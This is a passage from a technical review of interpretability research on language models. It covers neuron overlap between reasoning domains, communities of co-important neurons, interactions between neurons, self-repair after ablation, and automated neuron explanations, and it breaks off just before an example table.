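An overlap of 3.0% looks close to nothing, but two random lists would overlap far less. Suppose each list contains a share p of a model's N neurons. Two random lists have p²N neurons in common on average, and together they contain about 2pN − p²N different neurons, so

expected overlap ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

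For p = 0.001, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%, so the overlap between domains is about 60 times the chance level. In Mistral-Small-24B, two random lists of 1,311 neurons would share one or two. The model's actual lists for two tasks share about 80 neurons when the tasks come from different domains and about 260 when they come from the same one. The domains are therefore only partly separate, and some neurons matter in several of them. Even within a domain, two tasks typically share only about a fifth of their top neurons.

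The formula assumes that the lists are spread evenly over the model, but most of the top neurons are in middle-to-late layers. This raises the overlap expected by chance because both lists come from a smaller pool. If the model has L layers of equal size and a share qᵢ of each list lies in layer i, the expected number of shared neurons is L × Σqᵢ² times the formula's value. For lists spread evenly over a quarter of the layers, the expected overlap would be 0.2%. Even if both lists came entirely from one of Mistral-Small's 40 layers, it would be only about 2.0%, which is less than the model's actual overlap of 3.2% between domains.

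Layer concentration therefore can't explain the shared neurons. Some of them may be neurons that influence almost any prediction. Shilov and colleagues removed such "always on" neurons from their groups, but Han and colleagues' selection procedure doesn't filter them out.

The cut-off of 0.1% is arbitrary, so the researchers tried three others. The table adds the chance level from the formula above.

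| Share of neurons kept | Chance overlap | Overlap between domains | Overlap within domains | Within ÷ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.4 |

The domains look much less separate in the longer lists, where the overlap rises from 3.0% to 10.2%. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but this accounts for only part of the rise. Neurons further down the ranking seem to be less specialised.

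### Ablating one task's neurons and testing another

For the causal test, the researchers gave the model a problem from the target task and replaced the activations of the source task's neurons with their values from the other version of the same problem. Any of these neurons that carried the crucial detail would then favor the wrong answer. The researchers ran all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the source and target tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

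| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain combinations. Weighting each domain equally gives a within-domain drop of about 19 points and an overlap of about 11%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling its neurons harms social tasks more than others, but the difference isn't statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

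Han and colleagues do not report ablating random neurons, but the combinations from different domains provide much the same control. They remove the same number of neurons, all with high attribution for something and, apart from some of the language neurons, mostly from the same part of the model. General damage to the model would not produce a difference as large as that between 25.9 and 2.5.

A small drop between domains is harder to interpret, because resampling from a nearly identical problem tests only the detail that differs. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural probably has nearly the same activation on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so a small drop doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic without it.

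The researchers tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-32B, using zero and mean ablation. The table gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Value from the other version | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the neurons were set to average values or zero, the drops between domains were never more than 1.3 points, so the separation remains. But the groups look much less necessary. Losing the top neurons from a related task lowers the model's scores on physical and social problems by less than 4 points, perhaps because other neurons can do the same work. Han and colleagues acknowledge that most of the larger drops in the first column come from feeding the model misleading information.

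They also illustrate the separation with one question about a rubber band left in a hot car. After they zeroed language neurons, Qwen2.5-32B explained the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. After they zeroed physical reasoning neurons, it wrote fluent sentences that were wrong. To make the effects visible in a single answer, they had to zero 5% of the neurons, fifty times as many as in the main tests. At 5%, the main type of ablation causes a drop of 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 between them, so the two groups are less separate than the example suggests.

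### Similar tasks or similar prompts?

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, such as materials in physical problems and people and feelings in social ones, so the neurons they use might reflect the topic rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures, a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clustering by neuron overlap.

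They also used regression to test whether being in the same domain predicts overlap between tasks after controlling for prompt similarity. It does, adding 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations of overlap with three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 with the sentence model. The domain itself therefore plays a rather small role once similarity in meaning is measured well.

These controls compare the prompts, but the answers are also similar, and the researchers measured attribution just before the answer. Arithmetic, number sequences and many of the code problems all end in a number. A neuron that promotes numbers between 150 and 180, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found, could therefore appear on several of these lists without taking part in any calculation the tasks share.

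Many of the tasks are also closely related. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and three of those five test agreement between a word like "this" or "those" and its noun. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt with two worked examples. Shared neurons among such similar tasks are unsurprising. Overlap between less similar tasks, such as plural nouns and word meanings, would be stronger evidence of a "language" group, but the domain averages combine these pairs with the closely related ones.

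#### The comparison with GPT-2

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the procedure on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% in the other three domains, because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than between them, but excluding the language tasks removed most of this difference. They conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks and is not a product of the data or the method.

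GPT-2's result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model responds almost the same way to two versions, attribution has little to measure, and the top neurons it finds will be partly noise. We would then expect low overlap in GPT-2, whatever causes the overlap in larger models. The supplement describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but according to its own figures the effect is roughly half as large. Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for each large model. A better control would compare tasks that one large model can solve with similar tasks that it can't.

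### Choosing units by a contrast in activity

An earlier attempt to find brain-like groups borrowed its method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists locate the language network in a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. This comparison is called a localiser. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They ranked units by a t-statistic, the difference in average activity between the two sets divided by its standard error.

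Their units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not neurons. Ablating the top 1% left the models unable to write coherently. After this ablation, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". When the same number of random units were ablated instead, it still gave the usual ending. Ablating 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a similar contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and finds that different kinds of agreement share units.

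The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a multiple-demand network by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and found evidence of specialised units in only three of ten models. They also looked for a theory-of-mind network by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and found evidence of specialised units in only four of the ten.

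*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with more negative results, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Ablating the units the localisers selected did not do significantly more harm than ablating random units. On a set of maths problems, ablating the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating units selected with arithmetic did more harm than ablating units selected with stories about beliefs. These results fit the earlier evidence that a unit's activity predicts its causal effect poorly, though each theory-of-mind localiser used only 20 stories.

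Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also doubt the language result. They suggest that the localiser simply picked out units with activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Disturbing such units severely impairs a model. This objection is only partly convincing, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, so size alone wouldn't get the unit selected. But the random units weren't matched for size, and zeroing a large activation does more damage than zeroing a small one.

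The two studies' definitions of a language group also differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. Han and colleagues' language neurons hardly affect the other domains. Comparing sentences with non-words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues do, picks out almost anything that responds to meaningful text. Han and colleagues' minimal pairs cancel whatever the two versions share, including most of the work of reading them, which partly explains why their domains separate so cleanly.

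### Grammar and reasoning in smaller models

Hanna and colleagues used a different method to look for a similar division. They took the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, and functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. They studied five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

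These circuits vary in size, which limits how far they can overlap. The average circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their intersection over union would be only 0.24. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by making every list the same length, though a fixed length may be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

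The typical overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all the overlaps were well above chance, but there is little evidence in them of a single group for grammar. Every circuit contained every MLP, so most of what the circuits shared was connections between MLPs.

A second measure, cross-task faithfulness, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. It is the share of performance on one task that remains when only another task's circuit is kept. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types. The researchers repeated the analysis on individual coordinates of the vectors that heads and MLPs output, and the formal tasks again formed their own cluster. But a value of 0.11 means that one formal task's circuit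 recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, so the sharing is again only partial.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Overlap between connections is weak evidence of overlap between neurons, since two tasks can use the same MLP but different neurons inside it. Hanna and colleagues also chose more varied formal tasks, and only two of the five depend on telling singular from plural. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether a group is sufficient for another task, which Han and colleagues' ablations do not.

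### Is modularity a general principle?

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution to flight. Similarly, they argue that if brains and language models both develop separate groups of neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning, perhaps any system that has to do all of these things benefits from keeping them apart. A brain might also specialise to save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons, so saving energy can't be the only cause. The researchers propose instead that separate groups prevent different computations from interfering with each other while the model is working and while it is learning.

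The point about energy is good, but the comparison with wings holds only if the two systems developed independently, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Proofs, computer programs and stories about jealous friends tend to appear in different documents with different vocabularies, so a model could develop separate groups because its training data is already divided by subject. The six models aren't six independent cases either, since they are all transformers trained on large and probably overlapping collections of text. Training similar models on data divided differently would help distinguish the two explanations. Han and colleagues didn't test their own explanation, interference, in this study.

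The match with the brain also depends on how the researchers assigned the tasks. They recorded no brain activity, and they say nobody has directly tested many of the tasks against neural responses. Some assignments rest only on a general description of what a network does.

The multiple-demand network doesn't closely match the formal domain, because in people it responds more strongly to harder problems of many kinds, including spatial and memory tasks. A model organised in the same way should therefore use some of the same neurons for hard physical problems as for hard arithmetic, but not for easy versions of either. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks by subject and did not vary the difficulty within each subject, so their results don't test this prediction.

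## Groups found without choosing a task, and how their members share the work

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks before they looked for neurons, so their method could only find groups that serve one of those tasks. Shilov and colleagues first searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter to the same predictions in ordinary text, then asked what each group does. They call these groups communities.

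### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

The search used 10 million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. For each prompt, the researchers scored every neuron at the last token:

score = | n × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂n |

Here n is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. This is plain-gradient attribution with zero as the replacement value. The score ignores sign, so a neuron that works against the top prediction can score as high as one that supports it. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, for a total of 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where even single predictions seemed to depend on many neurons.

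They then counted how many prompts each pair of neurons shared and converted the counts to z-scores, so that neurons listed for many prompts wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose neurons A and B are each listed for 10,000 of the 10 million prompts. If they were independent, they would appear together on about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they actually appear together on 1,000, the z-score is about 313. The researchers connected two neurons only if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8.

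To divide this network into groups, they used the Leiden algorithm, which moves neurons between groups and merges groups for as long as this improves a quality score. Their score, the Constant Potts Model, is

quality = Σ over groups [W − γ × s(s − 1)/2]

where W is the sum of the z-scores inside a group, s is its number of neurons, and s(s − 1)/2 is its number of pairs. A group therefore raises the quality only if its average z-score per pair is above γ, the resolution. For example, three neurons with z-scores of 300, 300 and 100 average 233. They form one group at γ = 128, but at γ = 256 the algorithm does better by keeping only two of them together.

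No single resolution suits every group, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at resolutions of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of at most 128 neurons.

### Three tests on new prompts

A group that passes the z-score filter is still only a candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on another 10 million prompts by setting activations to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence from the intact prediction p. For a group C and a set of layers S, they required

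- **necessity:** KL(p ‖ prediction without C's neurons in S) ≥ 0.7
- **layer necessity:** KL(p ‖ prediction without any MLP neurons in S, except "always on" ones) ≥ 0.7
- **sufficiency:** KL(p ‖ prediction with only C and the "always on" neurons left in S) ≤ 0.2

The layer necessity test checks whether the prediction depends on the MLP neurons in those layers at all. If it doesn't, any group will seem sufficient. The "always on" neurons keep running in the last two tests, so sufficiency means that the group is enough together with them.

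S need not include every layer that the group occupies. The researchers listed the group's layers in order and tested every unbroken stretch of the list, which gives 21 stretches for a group in 6 layers and 465 for a group in 30. A prompt counts as "explained" if any group passes all three tests on any stretch. This gives each prompt many chances to count as explained, so the coverage figures need a control.

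### What the groups do

The search produced thousands of groups that pass on some prompts. The table shows eight of them, with the model's top prediction and its probability before and after the researchers removed each group.

| What the group does | Neurons | Layers | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes vowel-initial words after "an" | 6 | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential (0.75) | crucial (0.33) |
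| Selects "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "…into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Detects the plural "-s" | 9 | 7 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (0.13) | leaders (0.53) |
| Closes parentheses | 32 | 8 | "class Solution(object" | ): (0.96) | : (0.92) |
| Copies a name from earlier text | 7 | 4 | a warning about the file Delta.exe, ending in "should check the" | Delta (1.00) | location (0.85) |
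| Multiplies | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Promotes "each other" | 6 | 5 | "farmers often come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Holds down "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

Most groups do simpler things than multiplication. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, sort 5,281 groups into eight classes. It put 42.3% of them under common phrases and 19.5% under suppressing a particular word. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts the groups explained, because a few grammatical choices come up constantly. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad.

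### How much of the text they explain

At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single group passed across at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and across at least twelve on 3.3%. When groups were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one explained layer.

As a control, the researchers repeated the search with one million prompts and shuffled the neurons among the groups. Each shuffled group kept its size and layers, and each neuron appeared in as many groups as before.

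| How the groups were chosen | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation alone, three versions | 2.53% to 2.74% |

The grouping matters, since the shuffled groups contain the same neurons as the real groups but explain less than a third as many prompts. Groups chosen by activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled ones, which is more evidence that recordings alone aren't enough to find working groups. The shuffled groups probably pass because some neurons are necessary and sufficient by themselves in a single layer, so any group that contains one will pass. Some real groups must pass for the same reason. The control covers only the one-layer criterion, so nobody knows how often shuffled groups would pass over four or twelve layers.

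A group that passes in layer 20 explains only what the MLP neurons in that layer contribute to that prediction. Attention and the other 31 layers run as usual, and how they produce their share remains unknown. The result therefore does not show that small groups account for a tenth of the model's computation.

It is unclear whether the other 89.7% of prompts depend on small groups. The method covers only the last token, so in "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 at earlier positions. At each resolution, it assigns each neuron to only one group, although some probably belong to several. If a behaviour is rare in the sample, its neurons may also share too few prompts for the method to detect them as a group.

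### Six neurons after "an"

Shilov and colleagues studied the "an" group most closely. Its full version passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". To check the reverse, they took 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and intervened in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top word's probability |
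|---|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing this group of six harmed predictions more than removing almost all the neurons in these layers. The other neurons may favor words that don't fit after "an", an effect the six normally outweigh. The group matters less when the phrase itself determines the next word. Without the six, the model still predicts "example" after "to give you an".

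The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group passes, removed the other neurons in the six layers (again sparing the "always on" ones), and tested all 64 subsets of the group's six neurons. Three of these neurons are enough to show the pattern: number 11,888 in layer 14, number 3,846 in layer 5 and number 14,182 in layer 12.

| Group members removed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
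| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest. On its own, it reduces the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it changes almost nothing when the other five neurons are present.

### Measuring interaction

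Interaction is the effect of removing neurons together minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. With all six neurons present, the KL divergence is 0.06, so removing the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons together has an effect of 0.65 − 0.06 = 0.59. Removing either alone has an effect of at most 0.01. The interaction is therefore at least 0.59 − 0.02 = 0.57, nearly the whole joint effect. For the three neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12, the joint effect is 2.14, the single effects add up to at most 0.03, and the interaction is at least 2.11.

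The sign shows how the neurons share the work. Suppose a model's score is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails.

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means that the neurons are redundant and can replace each other. If the interaction is negative, each neuron is useful only with the other, which many researchers call synergy. Shilov and colleagues describe the "an" group as redundant voting, in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

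#### Votes that simply add up

A large interaction in KL divergence doesn't prove that the neurons affect one another. Suppose each of six neurons adds 2 to the logit of vowel-initial words relative to other words, and the rest of the model subtracts 3. Vowel-initial words lead by 9, so the model is almost certain that one comes next. If removing neurons reduces the lead to d, the KL divergence is about ln(1 + e^(−d)). It is 0.001 after one removal (d = 7), 0.05 after three (d = 3), and 3.05 after all six (d = −3). Each neuron contributes 2 whatever the others do, but the KL divergence hardly changes until the lead is nearly gone.

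Unequal votes of this kind can reproduce the "an" results, matching every value in the table to within 0.03. This fit uses weights of 4.6 for the layer-14 neuron, 4.2 for layer 5, 2.2 for layer 12 and 2.5 for the other three combined, with 4.5 on the opposing side. It also adds a constant 0.06 for the damage from the missing neurons outside the group. With so many adjustable numbers, a good fit isn't strong evidence that the votes are really added together. But because simple addition fits, the published KL values aren't enough to tell whether the neurons compensate for each other or just add to a lead that is larger than necessary.

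Measuring in logits avoids this problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, though with whole MLPs rather than neurons. The task is to predict a year later than one in the prompt. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374, removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216. The softmax can't have caused this, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing.

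### Groups with one critical member

Not every group still works after losing a member. In the group that copies names from earlier text, removing neuron 6,134 in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, even with the other six members in place. The "an" group and the copying group pass the same three tests, so passing them doesn't show whether a group can work without one of its members.

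Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group in logits. Each question is a chain of two steps, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. When Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about only the first step, the model's preferred answer changed to the answer to that step, for example from "Paris" to "France", in 28 of the 32 chains across the three models. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

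Changing the answer rarely required the full group. In the version of this test based on *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted above the noise threshold. Adding up the effects of individual neurons predicted the results well, although subsets typically had about 20% less effect than the sum predicted. These groups can therefore have interchangeable parts without much interaction between neurons.

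Interchangeable subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Additive votes would produce this pattern, because a smaller lead takes fewer votes to overturn. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

The same paper shows how zero ablation can mislead. In a model with 600 million parameters, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead on capital-city questions by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because their activations barely varied. The model needed a near-constant signal from them rather than information about the particular city. Shilov and colleagues also use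 zero ablation, so some of their groups may pass because they supply a similar signal. The "an" group is less likely to be one of these, since it passes almost exclusively after one word.

### Searching for neurons that need each other

Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for synergy directly. They used a model from economics called the hedonic game, in which each player ranks the groups it could join. Here the players are neurons, and a neuron's "preference" is a number the researchers compute from how well it combines with others.

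They score each pair of neurons in one of two ways. The cheaper score multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between their output directions. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 score 0.8 if they write at right angles and 0 if they write in the same direction. The other score uses ablation:

φ(i, j) = average of [score − score without i − score without j + score without both]

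This equals the two single losses minus the joint loss, so it has the opposite sign to the interaction above. It is +1 when both neurons are necessary and −1 when either is enough. The paper wrongly explains a positive value as meaning that removing both neurons has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Its labels, "synergy" for positive values and "redundancy" for negative ones, fit the formula. By this measure, interchangeable neurons like those in the "an" group would score low as partners.

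A neuron's utility in a group is its average φ with its three best partners there. A division of the neurons into groups is *stable* if no other group exists in which every member would have a higher utility than it has now. Nobody can check every possible group of 14,336 neurons, so the researchers accept a weaker guarantee: with a probability of at least 90%, no more than 10% of randomly drawn groups would upset the division. Their algorithm, PAC-Top-Cover, works as follows:

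1. Draw 800,000 random groups of 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the drawn group where its utility is highest, and draw arrows from it to its three best partners in that group.
3. Find a set of neurons that can all reach one another along the arrows and from which no arrow leads out. Make this set a group.
4. Remove the group and repeat with the remaining neurons.

If each neuron had only one arrow, with arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, the first group would be {1, 2}. Neuron 3 could then be grouped only with the remaining neurons. In Llama, a given neuron appears in only about 335 of the 800,000 random groups, alongside roughly 2,000 of the 14,335 other neurons it could be grouped with. A different random draw could therefore produce different groups.

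The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B after fine-tuning them as rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The fine-tuning changed only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14. They ablated a neuron by restoring its pre-fine-tuning weights, so the tests measure only what fine-tuning added. The table gives the results for Llama. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

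| How the groups were formed | Average φ within a group | Loss of ranking quality from ablating one group |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| k-means clustering of activations | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering of activations | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Hedonic game, correlation score | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hedonic game, ablation score | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The hedonic groups should have the highest φ, because the algorithm selects for it. Negative values for clusters also make sense, since neurons with similar activity are likely to do similar work. The loss of ranking quality is a fairer comparison, and it is roughly two to five times as large for the hedonic groups as for the clusters.

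These results are hard to accept as they stand, because the paper's definition implies that every φ should be exactly zero. It defines the score in φ as a linear function of the residual stream just after the layer's MLP. Neurons in one layer don't feed into each other, and their outputs add up at that point, so removing two of them must change the score by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The published values aren't zero, so the actual calculation must include a nonlinear step that the definition omits, perhaps a normalisation.

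The losses are also puzzlingly large. Fine-tuning raised Llama's ranking quality from 0.18 to 0.75, a gain of 0.57. Chowdhury and colleagues report about 500 groups of two or more neurons in each layer. If ablating a typical group lowered ranking quality by 0.14, the losses from about four groups would add up to the entire gain. The 0.14 average may cover only selected groups, or the losses from different groups may overlap heavily.

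The researchers also tested two simpler tasks, including predicting the share of query words that appear in a passage. Mistral seems not to have learned this task, since its mean squared error after fine-tuning was 10.94, while answering 0.5 every time would give at most 0.25. The method may still be a good way to look for synergy, and the researchers found groups with recognisable functions in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One group responded almost only to 0s and 8s, which share a round loop.

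### Self-repair

In the "an" experiments, the spare capacity was inside the group, but it can also be in later parts of the model that change their output when an earlier part is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They compared a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond.

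For most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower the top word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one.

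Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction. They concluded that a single simple explanation was unlikely, and identified two partial ones.

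The normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits can make up for part of a removed component's effect. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the right word has a logit of 10 and the stream shrinks by 2%, the logit rises by about 0.2, even if the remaining components' outputs stay the same. In many layers, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as only a rough guide.

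The other explanation involves individual neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most for removing one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no single neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

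#### Backup or counterweight?

"Repair" suggests that something switches on when a part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that account for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of removing these core neurons, they turned the true-or-false signal in them down gradually and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

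contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. When γ is constant, the neuron's contribution changes linearly with λ. With own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, for example, the neuron contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 once the signal is gone. If a neuron switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump.

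Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others, typically to within 9% of each component's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. On a second task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, the method could reach ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of them followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

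This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair on these two tasks is a reduction in opposition that was already there. It doesn't settle the wider dispute, because both tasks use a narrow range of prompts, while Rushing and Nanda found the noise on general text. The true-or-false experiment also covered only components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

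#### What single ablations miss

Under either account, the effect of removing one neuron can be smaller than what that neuron contributes in the intact model. Removing a single neuron can also fail to reveal backups, because they do little until the main components are gone.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the second problem in GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy a name and eight backups that can take over from them. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely distinguished the eight backups from other heads (AUROC 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the researchers removed the three main heads raised the AUROC to 0.94.

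Neuron searches that compute attribution only in the intact model could miss backups in the same way. If a search misses a group's backups, the group may fail a necessity test because the backups take over. Some of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues leave unexplained may therefore depend on small groups that their search found only in part.

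## Reading what individual neurons respond to

The searches described so far produce lists of neurons. To work out what these neurons do, researchers usually study them one at a time. They look at the text that activates a neuron most strongly, write down what the examples have in common, and check whether this explanation predicts the neuron's activity on other text. A public dispute about the method began in October 2026, when a researcher who had helped develop it argued that most neurons in modern models have one understandable meaning.

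### Writing and scoring an explanation

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. They showed GPT-4 some text that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and asked for a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 received only the explanation and some text, and guessed the activation at each token. Each explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

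Here is how two explanations of an imaginary neuron would score on five tokens.

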